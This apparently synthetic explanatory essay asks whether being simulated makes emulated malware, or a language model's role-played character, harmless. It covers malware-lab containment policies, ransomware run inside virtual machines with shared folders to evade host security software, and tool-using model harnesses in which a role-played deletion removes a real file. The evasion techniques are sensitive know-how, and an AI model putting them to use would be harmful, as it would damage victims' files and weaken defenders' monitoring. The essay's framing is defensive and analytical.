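# Emulated malware and language-model role-play: what makes a simulated process harmless

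## How a program or a character runs inside another system

Malware is software that damages computers, spies on their users or hands control of them to someone else. Security analysts study it by running it, usually inside an emulator or a virtual machine. An emulator is a program that imitates a computer closely enough to run other software, and a virtual machine is a software-defined computer that runs on a real one. Inside either one, the malware deletes files, encrypts disks and looks for other machines to infect, but nobody loses anything if the analysts have set up the environment properly.

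Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also run one thing inside another. The text they produce portrays a character who speaks or acts, such as the villain of a story, a named companion, or the polite assistant that answers by default. Some people argue that emulated malware is harmless because it is only simulated, and that a language model's characters, which are also only simulated, are therefore harmless too. This argument depends mostly on the claim that being simulated is what makes the malware harmless. Whether that claim holds depends on what physically happens when a program in an emulator, or a character in a text, deletes a file.

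### The emulator's loop

The real computer is the host, and the system running inside the emulator is the guest. Suppose the host is a modern laptop and the guest is an old office PC with a different processor. The emulator represents the PC as ordinary data. A few variables represent the processor's registers, which are small stores for the numbers it is working on. One long array of bytes represents the PC's memory, and another variable, the program counter, holds the address of the next guest instruction.

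The emulator then repeats a loop. It reads the instruction at that address, works out which operation it encodes, changes its variables or the array accordingly, and updates the program counter. For example, it carries out an instruction to add two registers by adding two of its own variables. After many millions of rounds, the guest has started its operating system and can run programs. The laptop's processor executes the emulator, which takes the guest's instructions as input, and never executes those instructions directly.

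The emulator also has to imitate devices. The guest's hard disk is usually one large file on the host, called a disk image. When guest software writes a block to its disk, the emulator works out where that block lies in the image and changes the bytes there. When guest software sends a packet through the virtual network card, the emulator likewise receives it as data. Depending on how it was configured, the emulator can then drop the packet, send back an invented reply, pass the packet to another guest, or send it out through the host's real network card.

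When a guest program deletes a file of accounts, the guest's operating system typically removes the file's name from a directory and marks its blocks as free. If the directory entry lies in block 1,000 of a virtual disk with 4,096-byte blocks, the emulator changes a few bytes just after position 4,096,000 of the disk image. The file is then gone for every program in the guest, while the disk image, which is one large file on the host, has slightly different contents. The analyst can undo the deletion by restoring a saved copy of the image.

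The host's files survived because the emulator's disk code writes only to the disk image. If the operator had connected the guest to a folder on the host, as many products allow, the same guest program could have deleted a real file.

### What a virtual machine guarantees

Interpreting every instruction takes time. *535 Lecture16*, a set of university course slides, notes that a guest's architecture can differ from the host's, "although emulation makes it slow". A virtual machine avoids most of this delay by letting the real processor execute most guest instructions directly, but this makes it less obvious what confines the guest. The computer scientists Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg gave the classic answer in 1974, when they set out three properties they required of a virtual machine monitor, the program that creates and supervises virtual machines.

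- Equivalence: a program under the monitor behaves as it would on the bare machine, apart from differences in timing and in the amount of memory or other resources available. The slides put it as looking like bare hardware, "but smaller".
- Resource control: the program cannot get at any resource that the monitor has not allocated to it, and the monitor can take back what it has allocated.
- Efficiency: instructions that neither affect the allocation of resources nor depend on it run directly on the hardware. Classical emulators fail this condition, though they can still provide equivalence and resource control.

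Resource control over memory takes one addition and one comparison. The monitor gives the guest a region that starts at real address *l* and is *b* units long. When the guest refers to its own address *a*, the processor uses real address *a* + *l*, as long as *a* is smaller than *b*. With *l* = 50,000 and *b* = 10,000, a guest that reads its address 200 gets the contents of real address 50,200. If it tries address 12,000, the processor traps, which means it stops the program, saves its state and jumps to a routine in the monitor.

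A guest that could change *l* and *b* would defeat the check, so the monitor has to intercept any attempt. Processors have a supervisor mode, in which every instruction is available, and a user mode, in which some are not. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a post by the teacher of a graduate operating-systems class, summarizes Popek and Goldberg's result as a rule that all sensitive instructions must be privileged. An instruction is sensitive if it reads or modifies supervisor state, and privileged if it traps when a program attempts it in user mode. If the rule holds, the monitor can run the entire guest in user mode, including the guest's own operating system. Additions and comparisons run without the monitor's intervention, while an instruction that would enlarge the guest's memory traps, and the monitor refuses it or imitates its effect within the guest's allotment.

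The 1974 theorem makes the rule a sufficient condition, and some machines that break it can still host guests with extra work. The DEC PDP-10 computer broke it with an instruction that returned the processor to user mode without trapping. If a guest operating system executed that instruction, the monitor would not detect the change of mode. The remedy was to interpret all of the guest's supervisor-mode code, which is closer to emulation.

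An analyst needs equivalence because malware that behaved differently in the guest would reveal very little about what it does to a victim. But equivalence provides no protection, since a more accurate imitation also makes the attack more realistic. Protection has to come from resource control. Popek and Goldberg left input and output devices out of their formal model, so memory was the only resource in their proof. Even with devices added, resource control guarantees only that a guest gets what the monitor allocates, not that the allocation is safe. A guest whose virtual network card connects to the open internet can attack strangers while its monitor satisfies all three conditions.

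Running one simulation inside another does not in itself make a program safer. A virtual machine monitor can run inside a copy of itself if it does not depend on timing, and this nesting can repeat until memory runs out. A program several levels down still behaves as it would on a real machine, and it can reach anything that every layer above it lets through.

Safety depends on a process's channels, which are the paths by which what happens inside it can change something outside it. Shared folders and network connections are channels, and so is a person who reads the guest's screen and acts on it. Containment means controlling these channels so that nothing harmful passes through them. A sandbox is an environment that engineers build, sometimes with a virtual machine, to run untrusted software with restricted access to anything outside.

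### The language model's loop

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given a sequence of *n* tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, the distribution assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A neural network trained on an enormous body of text computes the distribution.

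Software generates a reply by repeatedly sampling a token from the model's predictions. After "The guard unlocked the", a model might assign 60 per cent to "door", 20 per cent to "gate", and the rest to thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. If it draws "gate", the model bases all its later predictions on text that includes that word.

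Like an emulator, a language model keeps a state, applies a rule to it and carries the result into the next round. The emulator's state is the guest's registers, memory and devices, and its rule comes from a processor's specification. The language model's state is the text so far, and its rule is whatever the network learned in training, with the continuation chosen partly at random. There is no specification to check the result against, so a character has nothing like the equivalence property. For example, a fictional locksmith may describe locks correctly or incorrectly.

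The text a language model writes usually has a character in it, who is easy to confuse with the model. An online writer known as Janus argued in 2022 for keeping the two apart. Scott Alexander's essay *Janus' Simulators* recounts that earlier theorists had debated whether an AI should be an agent that pursues a goal unaided, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. Janus held that GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, was instead a simulator that could simulate agents, genies and oracles, among other things.

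Shanahan and colleagues distinguish a simulator from the characters it produces, which they call simulacra. The simulator is the model together with the sampling loop and a user interface, and the simulacra come into being only when it runs. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot plays the person who has thought of an object, answers yes-or-no questions, and at the end names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. No object was fixed beforehand, unless the chatbot first noted one in text hidden from the user, an exception the paper allows for. Characters work in a similar way on this account. The text so far is compatible with a range of speakers, and each new line narrows the range.

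In an interview with Will Petillo, the AI safety researcher Robert Kralisch compares a language model to physics, a set of rules that carries any scene forward. If a user drops a story halfway and starts on something else, the model continues the new text, regardless of what the hero of the story was trying to achieve. Kralisch says this comparison predicts models' behaviour fairly well, but he does not claim to know that it is true.

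The distinction between simulator and character is clearest for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Companies train their chatbots further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to push the model towards the kind of reply they prefer. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction may start to break down under such training, and nearly everyone who uses a chatbot uses a model that has had it. But even if we grant, for the sake of the comparison with emulated malware, that every character is fully simulated, we still need to know where its text goes to judge whether it is harmless.

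### The harness

A language model only outputs probabilities for tokens. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, feeds it input and uses its output. In a simple chatbot, the harness puts a description of the assistant before the user's words, shows the reply, and adds each new message to the text. Kralisch recalls that many people found this reassuring, because a system that only produces text "cannot do anything else in the real world".

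Some harnesses, the programs that pass text to and from a language model, include tools, such as one that sends email and another that deletes files. The model's input then describes each tool and the format for using it. When the model outputs text in that format, known as a tool call, the harness reads the tool's name and the details, runs the matching function, and appends the result to the text, from which the model continues. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues listed calculators, calendars and external websites among the things researchers had already connected to language models, and warned that a role-played action has real consequences once the model has access to email or a bank account.

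A user asks a language model for a story about Mara, a clerk who destroys her employer's ledger. The model writes that Mara opens a folder, selects the ledger file and presses the delete key. The harness displays this passage, which adds a few sentences to the text but deletes no file from any disk.

Suppose the user then moves the story to a harness with a file tool that can access the folder where the user keeps real accounts, including a file called "ledger". The model again writes Mara's part, but this time its output includes a call to the delete tool with that file's name. The harness passes the request to the operating system, which removes the file. Mara is still fictional, and the network computed probabilities and the software drew tokens just as they had before, but the user has lost the real accounts in that file.

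The user could have prevented the loss of the ledger by running the harness and its tool in a virtual machine that held only a copy of the folder. The tool call would then have changed only some bytes in a disk image, as the malware's deletion did, and the original ledger would still be there. The fiction doesn't protect the file, but the virtual machine would, whether the model was playing a character or doing routine office work.

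The harness does roughly the same job as an emulator's device code, turning events inside the process into effects elsewhere. An emulator's disk code usually writes only to a disk image unless someone connects it to something more. But people usually build tools into a harness so that the model's output can reach real files, mail and websites, which makes the assistant more useful.

For each program or character, we therefore need to ask both whether the process was simulated and what its output could reach. The answer to the second question has to include people as well as machines, because a reader can act on Mara's words even if no tool is connected.

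## GQ, a laboratory that ran live malware under a containment policy

To learn what a piece of malware does, analysts have to let it act, but many kinds of malware act mainly on other people's computers. In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe a laboratory they had developed and operated for six years to deal with this problem. They deliberately infected its machines, let a small part of the malware's traffic out to the internet, and kept the rest inside.

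Much of the malware they studied consisted of bots. A bot gives a remote operator control of the computer it infects. The operator of a botnet, a collection of such computers, can use command-and-control servers to order them to send spam, join a flood of traffic that knocks a website offline, or relay someone else's attack. A bot with free access to the internet carries out these orders against real victims. Cutting off all access prevents this harm, but the bot then cannot fetch its orders and does very little worth studying. This need for outside contact is common among malware. In *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds*, Alwabel, Shi and colleagues ran 600 malware samples for 20 minutes each, and 390 of them tried to reach a remote computer.

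The dilemma was milder when GQ began, because its first purpose was to catch worms, which copy themselves from one machine to the next. A worm only needs another machine to infect, so a laboratory can divert the worm's outgoing connections to a second laboratory machine. GQ caught 66 distinct worms this way in early 2006. Diverting connections to a spare machine does not work for a bot, because that machine cannot answer in place of the bot's operator.

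Kreibich and colleagues therefore wanted to give the malware the outside contact it needed, without letting it do harm through that contact or detect any interference. They had a scientific motive as well as ethical and legal ones. If an infected machine attacks strangers for long enough, internet providers and security firms put its address on blacklists and refuse its traffic. The malware then behaves differently, and the measurements no longer represent an ordinary infection.

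### The gateway and the containment server

GQ's infected machines, which the team called inmates, were on an inmate network. A single computer, the gateway, stood between this network, the outside internet, and a separate management network that staff used to control the farm. Each inmate had its own numbered segment of the network, so two inmates could exchange traffic only if the gateway connected them.

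Whenever an inmate opened a connection, the gateway passed the details to another machine, the containment server, which looked up the rules for that inmate and returned a verdict. Depending on the verdict, the gateway forwarded the connection unchanged, slowed it down, dropped it, redirected it to a different target, reflected it to a server inside the farm, or had the containment server rewrite the contents in transit. The rules make up a containment policy, which determines what traffic may leave and what happens to the rest.

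Kreibich and colleagues illustrate rewriting with an inmate that requests a program called "bot.exe" from a web server. The containment server intercepts the request and fetches a different file from the web server. It withholds that file and sends the inmate the standard reply for a file that does not exist. The malware does not obtain the program, but as far as it can detect, it has had a normal exchange with a web server.

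A safety filter in the gateway limited how fast inmates could open connections, both overall and to any single destination. A faulty rule might let the wrong traffic out, but only at a limited rate.

In the first version of GQ, the gateway contained a fixed nine-step policy designed for worms, and changing it meant shutting the system down. The team later moved the rules to the containment server so that they could write a separate policy for each kind of malware. They never built a way to verify automatically that a policy did what its author intended, which they call a deficiency. Instead, they relied on hourly and daily reports of what the gateway had done and checked whether the inmates' addresses appeared on blacklists.

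### Starting from total denial

The team first ran each new piece of malware under a policy that diverted every outgoing connection to a sink server, a machine inside the farm that accepts whatever it receives without giving a meaningful reply. The diverted connections often showed what the malware was trying to contact, and sometimes why. The analysts then looked for the connections that seemed to fetch commands, permitted those as narrowly as they could, and ran the malware again. They repeated this until the command traffic could reach the internet and everything else stayed in the farm.

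A narrow permission might allow only web requests whose addresses matched a particular pattern. Allowing all web traffic would have been too permissive, because a bot can get its commands over the web and use the same protocol to attack the databases behind websites.

In one of GQ's activity reports, an inmate infected with Grum, a spam bot, made 682 connections to its command server and 144,997 connections to deliver mail. The gateway forwarded the command connections and reflected all the mail connections to an imitation mail server. Fewer than one in 200 of the connections left the farm, but the analysts still collected more than 93,000 transfers of spam.

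The team saw the value of denying traffic by default in 2008, while studying the Storm botnet. Their inmates were proxy bots, which relayed commands between the operators and the bots that sent spam. The policy permitted the command traffic and sent all other outgoing traffic to the sink. In June the analysts noticed file-transfer connections arriving there. Someone higher up in the botnet was trying to use the inmates to log in to websites with known passwords and insert malicious code into their pages. Articles on Storm at the time often stated that its proxy bots did not take part in attacks. If the team had relied on those articles and written a looser policy, the attacks would have reached the websites.

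A year later, bots of the Waledac family stopped working when the sink did not greet them as Google's mail server would have, so the team let a single non-spam test message through to a Gmail server. Soon afterwards, the inmates' addresses appeared on a blacklist. Waledac's bots introduced themselves to mail servers with an unusual word, which Google recognized and reported to blacklist providers. The message itself seems to have done no damage, but it revealed something that the analysts did not know it contained. The team stopped permitting even test messages.

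The team then had to make the imitation mail server more convincing. They changed it to fetch the real server's greeting and pass that on to the bot. It also followed the official mail standard too strictly. Some bots formatted addresses incorrectly or greeted the server twice, and their conversations with the imitation server never reached the text of a message. Kreibich and colleagues expected malware writers to keep adding checks and analysts to keep adding detail to satisfy them.

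Denying traffic by default also protects outsiders when analysts misidentify a sample. In February 2010 the team found a sample that sometimes behaved like the MegaD bot and sometimes like the Grum bot. A policy written for either family would have suited it only some of the time. The analysis might have failed, but traffic the rules did not recognize would still have gone to the sink.

### Emulated, virtual and physical inmates

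Some of GQ's inmates were virtual machines, some ran in the emulator QEMU, and others were small physical PCs, on which the malware ran directly on the real processor with no simulated computer around it. The gateway treated traffic from all three kinds in the same way. The physical PCs needed an extra service to give them network addresses and a procedure for reinstalling their software, but they had the same isolation from other inmates and the same kinds of containment policy.

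The team used physical PCs because malware often checks whether it is in a virtual machine and stops if it is. In practice, emulators and virtual machines fall short of the equivalence that Popek and Goldberg required. Alwabel and colleagues wrote 19,412 tests of individual processor instructions and ran them on physical machines, emulators and virtual machines, and 47.6 per cent of the tests exposed a difference. They chose extreme values to provoke differences, so an ordinary program would meet far fewer, but malware can recognise an emulator or virtual machine from a single difference that it can detect reliably.

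On a physical PC, malware could delete files from a real disk. This was acceptable because the disk held nothing anyone needed. A controller restarted the PC over the network and installed a fresh copy of Windows, which took about six minutes. The gateway handled the PC's connections just as it handled those of an emulated inmate.

This is strong evidence that simulation doesn't make emulated malware harmless. Strangers on the internet had the same protection from the malware on the physical PCs, which was not simulated. If the gateway had forwarded an emulated bot's mail, people would have received the spam.

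Emulation and virtualization protected the laboratory's own servers as long as resource control held. Kreibich and colleagues, like others who ran malware in virtual machines, assumed that it could not break out. This assumption can fail, because virtual machine software has had flaws that let a guest run code on its host. The physical PCs did not depend on this assumption because they had no host underneath them.

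### The traffic that still leaves

GQ's method works only if the command traffic it permits is safe to send. Researchers at the University of Washington who ran a similar project, Botlab, came to doubt that such traffic was safe. *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab* (John, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2009) describes a platform that combined information about spam arriving at the university with the spam that captive bots tried to send. Botlab applied one fixed policy to all its bots. The policy dropped traffic to ports (the numbered addresses of services on a computer) that were reserved for system services or associated with known vulnerabilities. It also limited connection rates, the amount of data sent, and how long each bot could run.

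Even so, they stopped analysing new samples. They explained, in a passage that Kreibich and colleagues quote, that a command message that looks benign could still cause bots outside the laboratory to send harmful traffic. This concern also applied to GQ, because its Storm inmates were relays, which pass on commands within the botnet.

Kreibich and colleagues reply that safety and usefulness are separate goals. They concede that a botnet's operators can make malware stop working under containment. For example, a spammer could plant test addresses among the targets and shut down any bot whose messages never reach them. This would ruin the experiment but hurt nobody outside the laboratory. In their experience, tight containment could guarantee that harm was prevented, and they expected this to remain true until attack traffic and command traffic became too blended to tell apart.

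Alwabel and colleagues are less confident, arguing that once any traffic leaves a laboratory, nobody can guarantee that it carries no risk, since even an ordinary web page request becomes part of an attack if enough machines send it at once. GQ's safety filter partly addresses that example by limiting what the farm's own machines can contribute. It does not address Botlab's objection, which concerns what a relayed command leads other machines to do. The guarantee is convincing for attacks launched from inside the farm, but much less so for the further effects of permitted messages.

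Cutting the connection removes this remaining risk but weakens the research. *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* (Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti, 2012) compares four ways of connecting a sandbox to the internet. It rates each for containment and for the quality of the analysis, which includes whether an analyst can repeat the experiment and get the same result.

| Connection to the internet | Containment | Quality of analysis |
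|---|---|---|
| Full access | Poor | Partial |
| Particular ports blocked or redirected | Partial | Partial |
| Imitations of common services | Good | Partial |
| No connection | Good | Poor |

Even full access earns only a partial rating for quality, because the malware's behaviour then depends on servers the analyst does not control. Operators often run command servers on hijacked computers, and these servers may disappear within days, so a sample may no longer do anything when an analyst returns to it after two weeks.

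Graziano and colleagues tried to improve on these options by recording the malware's network exchanges and replaying them. Their system, Mozzie, builds a branching script for each remote address and port that a sample contacts. Each branch pairs a pattern for a possible request with the answer to send. When a request fits a pattern, Mozzie returns the stored answer, and nothing leaves the laboratory. Otherwise, Mozzie connects to the real server, repeats the earlier messages to bring the exchange to the same point, forwards the new request, and adds the server's answer to the script.

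They tested Mozzie on ten samples and counted a sample as fully contained once it had completed five runs in a row without contacting a real server. Nine samples met this standard. The tenth was a version of the Koobface bot that kept changing the names and addresses of the servers it used, and Mozzie could replay only 72 per cent of its traffic. On average, Mozzie needed about 14 recordings of a sample's traffic to build an adequate script.

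While Mozzie is learning, though, it forwards requests to real servers to get its early recordings. Graziano and colleagues accept that full containment of a completely new sample is impossible in general. Their method suits malware that someone has already run, or a disguised variant that behaves the same way. It works less well on malware that chooses its actions at random, and the version they built could not handle encrypted traffic.

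Mozzie's scripts and GQ's imitation mail server are simulations too, but they simulate the internet rather than the infected computer. They protect outsiders by receiving traffic that would otherwise have gone to a real machine. Unplugging the network cable would protect outsiders just as well, but the simulation keeps the malware running so that the analyst can observe it.

Analysts can also make an experiment more realistic without letting any more traffic out. Alrawi, Wong and colleagues, in *SoK*, filled a sandbox with 280 fake documents, installed 18 ordinary programs and used a script to imitate a person using the mouse and keyboard. On average, malware there produced malicious network activity 4.5 times as often as in a sandbox with default settings. The two sandboxes were different products, so these additions may explain only part of the difference.

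### What other laboratories reported

Containment received far less attention in two widely used systems from the same period. One was Anubis, which its author Bayer (2009) says developed from a tool called TTAnalyze. According to Bayer, Moser and colleagues, TTAnalyze ran each program in an emulated operating system and recorded which Windows functions it called. Kreibich and colleagues quote an early paper on the system, which warns that malware running directly on an analyst's computer could easily escape and infect other machines. They add that the paper then discusses the technical side of monitoring and doesn't return to safety.

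The other system, CWSandbox, ran malware in virtual machines and could also use physical ones. Its authors acknowledged that using it "might cause some harm to other machines connected to the network". The operators of both systems may have been more careful than their publications suggest. Graziano and colleagues learned from informal conversations with maintainers that public sandboxes commonly blocked or diverted traffic to the ports that worms used to spread between Windows machines. This stops worms from spreading through those ports, but it doesn't stop harmful traffic that uses the same ports as legitimate traffic.

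*Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, published in 2012 by Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, examined how typical this was by surveying 36 academic papers from the previous six years that had relied on running malware. Three-quarters of the papers gave the malware internet access. Rossow and colleagues judged containment relevant to 28 of the 36, leaving out, for example, experiments with malware rebuilt to control its network access. Of those 28 papers, 71 per cent did not mention containment, 21 per cent described a containment policy, and two reported deliberately using none. At the most prestigious conferences, 64 per cent of the relevant papers did not mention containment.

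These researchers may have taken precautions that their papers don't mention. Some may have left the details to technical reports, although Rossow and colleagues looked for such reports and found that few described a policy. Kreibich and Paxson, who helped build GQ, also co-wrote the survey and had an obvious interest in the subject, but the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. The figures show that researchers in this field could publish work on live malware without explaining how they kept it from attacking anyone.

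Rossow and colleagues recommended that researchers consider giving malware internet access, because it makes experiments more realistic. At a minimum, they wanted researchers to redirect spam and attempted infections, suppress floods of traffic, and publish their containment policy.

The more recent review by Alrawi and colleagues covers 84 papers published up to 2021, chosen from more than 350. It found that 46 per cent of the papers on detecting malware discussed safety or ethics, as did 35 per cent of those that observed how malware behaves and none of those on malware that resists analysis. This is a looser test than the one Rossow and colleagues applied, and many of the papers are older than their 2012 survey, so the results cannot show whether practice has improved. But they give little reason to think that describing containment has become routine.

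Alrawi and colleagues also found that researchers rarely use physical machines. Most choose emulators or virtual machines, which are easier to adapt and run in large numbers, and which isolate the malware from the host computer. For safety, Alrawi and colleagues recommend separating the whole analysis system from real networks, offering the malware as few network services as possible, and redirecting or reflecting its traffic. In their own experiments, they put one of their two sandboxes on a separate network that still had internet access. They stopped each sample there after at most two minutes to limit any attack it might launch on outside machines.

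## Ransomware that ran inside a virtual machine and encrypted real files

In May 2020 the security company Sophos reported an attack in which criminals installed their own virtual machine on a victim's computers and ran ransomware inside it, for almost the opposite purpose to an analyst's. Ransomware is malware that encrypts files so that nobody can read them without a key, and its operators demand payment for the key. This ransomware ran in a guest, but it encrypted the victim's own files on real disks.

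Criminals had used the program, called Ragnar Locker, since at least December 2019, according to *Ragnar Locker* (2020) in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Mark Stockley's *The ransomware that attacks you from inside a virtual machine* describes how the gang worked. Its members broke into a company's network, made themselves administrators, explored, deleted backups, and only then released the ransomware by hand. They often stole data first, to put more pressure on the victim. In April 2020 they attacked the energy company Energias de Portugal, claimed to have taken 10 terabytes of data, and demanded 1,580 bitcoin, then worth about $11 million.

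### A computer delivered with the ransomware

Mark Loman, Sophos's director of engineering, wrote in *Ragnar Locker ransomware deploys virtual machine to dodge security* that the attackers installed a 2009 version of VirtualBox, a program that runs virtual machines, and a 282-megabyte disk image containing a stripped-down copy of Windows XP. The image was more than 5,000 times the size of the ransomware on it, which took up 49 kilobytes. The attackers built the ransomware separately for each victim and put the victim's name in the ransom note. In a comment printed in SecurityWeek's *Ragnar Locker Ransomware Uses Virtual Machines for Evasion*, Loman said that they had sent the virtual machine to hundreds of computers at once.

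Part of the attack took place directly on the host. Before the guest started, the attackers deleted the copies Windows uses to restore earlier versions of files and tried to shut down security software. They also gave the guest access to every disk the host could reach, including removable drives and the company's shared network drives.

A guest's writes normally go to its disk image, but writes to a shared folder go through the host to a real disk. Suppose the company kept a payroll file on one of the shared disks. When the ransomware reads the file, the guest's copy of Windows sends the request to VirtualBox, which passes it to the host's operating system. The host reads the real disk, and VirtualBox returns the contents to the guest. The ransomware encrypts them and writes the result back by the same route, overwriting the real payroll file. Restoring a saved copy of the disk image would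 repair the guest, but the payroll file would still be unreadable.

Loman described the virtual machine as "like a ghost able to interact with the material world". It could reach real files because the attackers had switched on shared folders, a standard feature of virtualization software.

### Why the host's security software did not recognize the ransomware

Companies protect individual computers with security products that scan files and monitor running programs. Sophos Intercept X, for example, watches for programs that behave like ransomware. Sophos researchers Andrew Brandt and Peter Mackenzie explain in *Maze attackers adopt Ragnar Locker virtual machine technique*, an account of a later attack, that Intercept X intercepts the Windows functions ransomware calls to encrypt a disk.

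Ragnar Locker was calling the functions of the guest's Windows, where no security software was running. It had no process of its own on the host. The host's VirtualBox process opened and changed the files in shared folders, as it does for anyone who uses that feature. The host's security software therefore attributed the encryption to a legitimate program from a well-known company. According to Brandt in *The realities of ransomware*, protection did not start immediately because the security software trusted VirtualBox.

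Stockley points out that the designers of the boundary around a guest assumed the guest was hostile and the host friendly, but the Ragnar Locker gang controlled both. The gang mainly worried about the host's security software, and the boundary protected the ransomware from it. Because the gang also controlled the host's settings, it could keep that protection while giving the ransomware access to the files.

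Brandt writes that the attackers turned to a virtual machine because the ransomware could not encrypt anything while Intercept X was loaded. Sophos sells Intercept X, so it had a commercial interest in presenting the virtual machine as a last resort for attackers its product had stopped. The technical explanation does not depend on that claim, because any product that monitored only the host's processes would have had the same difficulty with the virtual machine.

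The attack was conspicuous even though the ransomware's process was hidden. It is odd for an administrator to install an old copy of VirtualBox and hundreds of megabytes of Windows on many office computers. Loman, in *Hackers hid ransomware in virtual machines*, called it "a bold, noisy move" that might work in networks without proper protection against ransomware. Sophos observed the ransomware encrypting files, but its reports do not name the victim or estimate its losses.

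### The same guest with and without the shared disks

An analyst could run the same copy of Ragnar Locker on Windows XP in the same version of VirtualBox, without sharing any of the host's disks with the guest. The processor would execute the ransomware's instructions the same way, but the ransomware would encrypt only the virtual disk.

If the attackers had not connected the host's disks to the virtual machine, their ransomware could have encrypted only the copy of Windows they had brought with them. A program inside a virtual machine can therefore do real harm if it has access to the host's disks. Conversely, GQ ran malware on physical PCs, and the laboratory's containment policy still protected outsiders.

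The program that encrypted the files ran in the guest, so being simulated did not make it harmless. This is true even if the virtual machine was only a disguise, since the gang already had administrator powers over the host and could have started the ransomware there. The harm also depended on the break-in, because without it nobody could have installed the guest or shared the disks.

Sophos's reports describe no virtual machine escape, in which a guest exploits a flaw to take control of something outside that it was never given. The guest used disks that VirtualBox had allocated to it on the instructions of whoever controlled the host. In Popek and Goldberg's terms, resource control could hold throughout an attack like this one. The attack therefore provides no evidence about how well a virtual machine set up to contain malware would resist a guest trying to break out.

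### The Maze attack and a doubtful case from 2021

Another gang used the method within about two months, attacking an organization in the Asia-Pacific region with Maze ransomware in July 2020. Greg Iddon recounts in *MTR Casebook* that the gang first tried to encrypt more than 700 computers and demanded $15 million, although Intercept X had blocked the attempt. After a second attempt also failed, they tried again a few hours later with a virtual machine, aiming only at the main file server.

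The guest ran Windows 7 instead of Windows XP, which increased the disk image to 1.9 gigabytes, although the ransomware itself was only 494 kilobytes. Brandt and Mackenzie found that whoever prepared the virtual machine knew something about the victim's network, because its settings already included two of the organization's shared drives. They infer that the attackers meant to encrypt files on those drives as well as on the local machine.

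The Sophos team had also responded to the Ragnar Locker attack and recognized the method. It stopped this one before any files were encrypted, and the organization did not pay. The guest could reach the shared drives, so the files on them were in danger until the team intervened. This gang built a virtual machine only after the security product had blocked simpler attempts, which also supports Brandt's account of the attackers' motive.

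Maze's operators probably learned the method from the Ragnar Locker gang. Iddon reports that Maze had been letting other groups, including Ragnar Locker, publish stolen data on its website, and that the groups seem to have shared tactics in return.

A third case is less certain. Symantec's *Ransomware*, published in June 2021, describes an attempted attack in which criminals installed VirtualBox and a guest that appeared to run Windows 7, and set up shared folders on the host. Symantec never obtained the disk image, but suspected that the guest contained Conti ransomware. It also found another kind, Mount Locker, running directly on one of the same computers, which would defeat the purpose of hiding ransomware in a guest. Symantec suggests that the attackers tried the virtual machine, failed, and then ran ransomware directly on the host.

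Symantec took its finding as evidence that a growing number of ransomware attackers were using virtual machines. Dark Reading's headline, *VMs Help Ransomware Attackers Evade Detection, But It's Uncommon*, was more cautious, and three known groups in just over a year are weak evidence of a trend.

### Hidden virtual machines from 2024 to 2026

Attackers have continued to hide in virtual machines, but in most of the recent cases they used the guest as a base inside the victim's network, where they could keep tools, steal passwords and receive instructions, rather than to encrypt files directly. Such a guest needs only a network connection, not access to the host's disks.

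One victim was MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue. MITRE's *Infiltrating Defenses* (2024) reports that intruders created their own virtual machines within its VMware system and used them to prepare further activity and keep their access. In November of that year, *CRON#TRAP* (Iuzvyk and Peck, 2024) described a campaign that delivered a small emulated Linux computer through phishing emails. It ran in QEMU, the emulator that also ran some of GQ's inmates, and contained a backdoor that automatically connected to the attackers' server. The backdoor gave the attackers a way in even though it ran inside an emulated computer.

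Windows Sandbox is a Microsoft feature that provides a temporary, isolated copy of Windows for running untrusted software. ESET's *Operation AkaiRyū* found that in 2024 the espionage group MirrorFace ran a remote-access program inside it, which concealed the program from security tools. Risky Bulletin's *Chinese APT abuses Windows Sandbox to go invisible on infected hosts* adds that the group gave the sandbox access to a folder on the host and to the network, so the program could reach both even though it ran inside a product intended for containment.

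In April 2026 Sophos reported an increase in attacks that used QEMU to avoid detection. Morgan Demboski, in *QEMU abused to evade detection and enable ransomware delivery*, describes two campaigns that Sophos had identified since late 2025:

- In the earlier campaign, first observed in November 2025, a hidden Linux guest gave attackers a remote connection and held tools for stealing passwords and data. Sophos considers it highly likely that the campaign was linked to ransomware called PayoutsKing.
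- In a campaign first observed in February 2026, the attackers installed their tools in the guest after starting it, then used them to explore the victim's network and collect passwords. The attackers did different things at different victims afterwards, which suggests to Demboski that the original intruders had sold their access.

Demboski also lists reports from 2020, March 2024 and May 2025 of attackers using QEMU in this way. In the 2025 case, the attackers eventually delivered ransomware called 3AM.

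These reports show that Ragnar Locker was not the only case, but they do not show how common the practice is. Security companies mostly learn about attacks on their own customers, and hidden virtual machines that nobody finds go uncounted. Attackers do not always keep using the method. From February 2026, Sophos saw the group behind PayoutsKing abandon QEMU for other means of remote access.

Defenders can still look for the virtualization software. MITRE ATT&CK's entry *Hide Artifacts* (2020) recommends removing virtualization features an organization does not need, blocking unapproved virtualization programs, and checking for unexpected virtual machines.

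Defenders can also watch the guest's connections. In *Curly COMrades*, Schipor and Zugec investigated an espionage group that had hidden a Linux guest on Windows computers in 2025. They say the group supports Russian interests. The guest needed only 120 megabytes of disk space and 256 megabytes of memory. It ran one program that carried out the group's commands and another that relayed its network traffic. Security software on the host could not inspect these programs in the usual way, but their messages had to leave through the host's network connection, and a monitoring tool there could detect and block them.

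## Language-model characters whose actions reached only a simulated world

Ragnar Locker's operators ran their ransomware on a simulated computer connected to real disks. Researchers who experiment on language models often do the opposite, giving a character tools that seem to send email or change records but affect only a world the researchers invented.

### Twenty-five characters in a video game

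An early example was harmless in its subject matter too. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a small town called Smallville, in which ChatGPT played all 25 inhabitants. Smallville was a sandbox in the gaming sense, a world like that of The Sims where players can do more or less what they like. Its purpose was to produce believable behaviour, not to confine anything as a security sandbox does.

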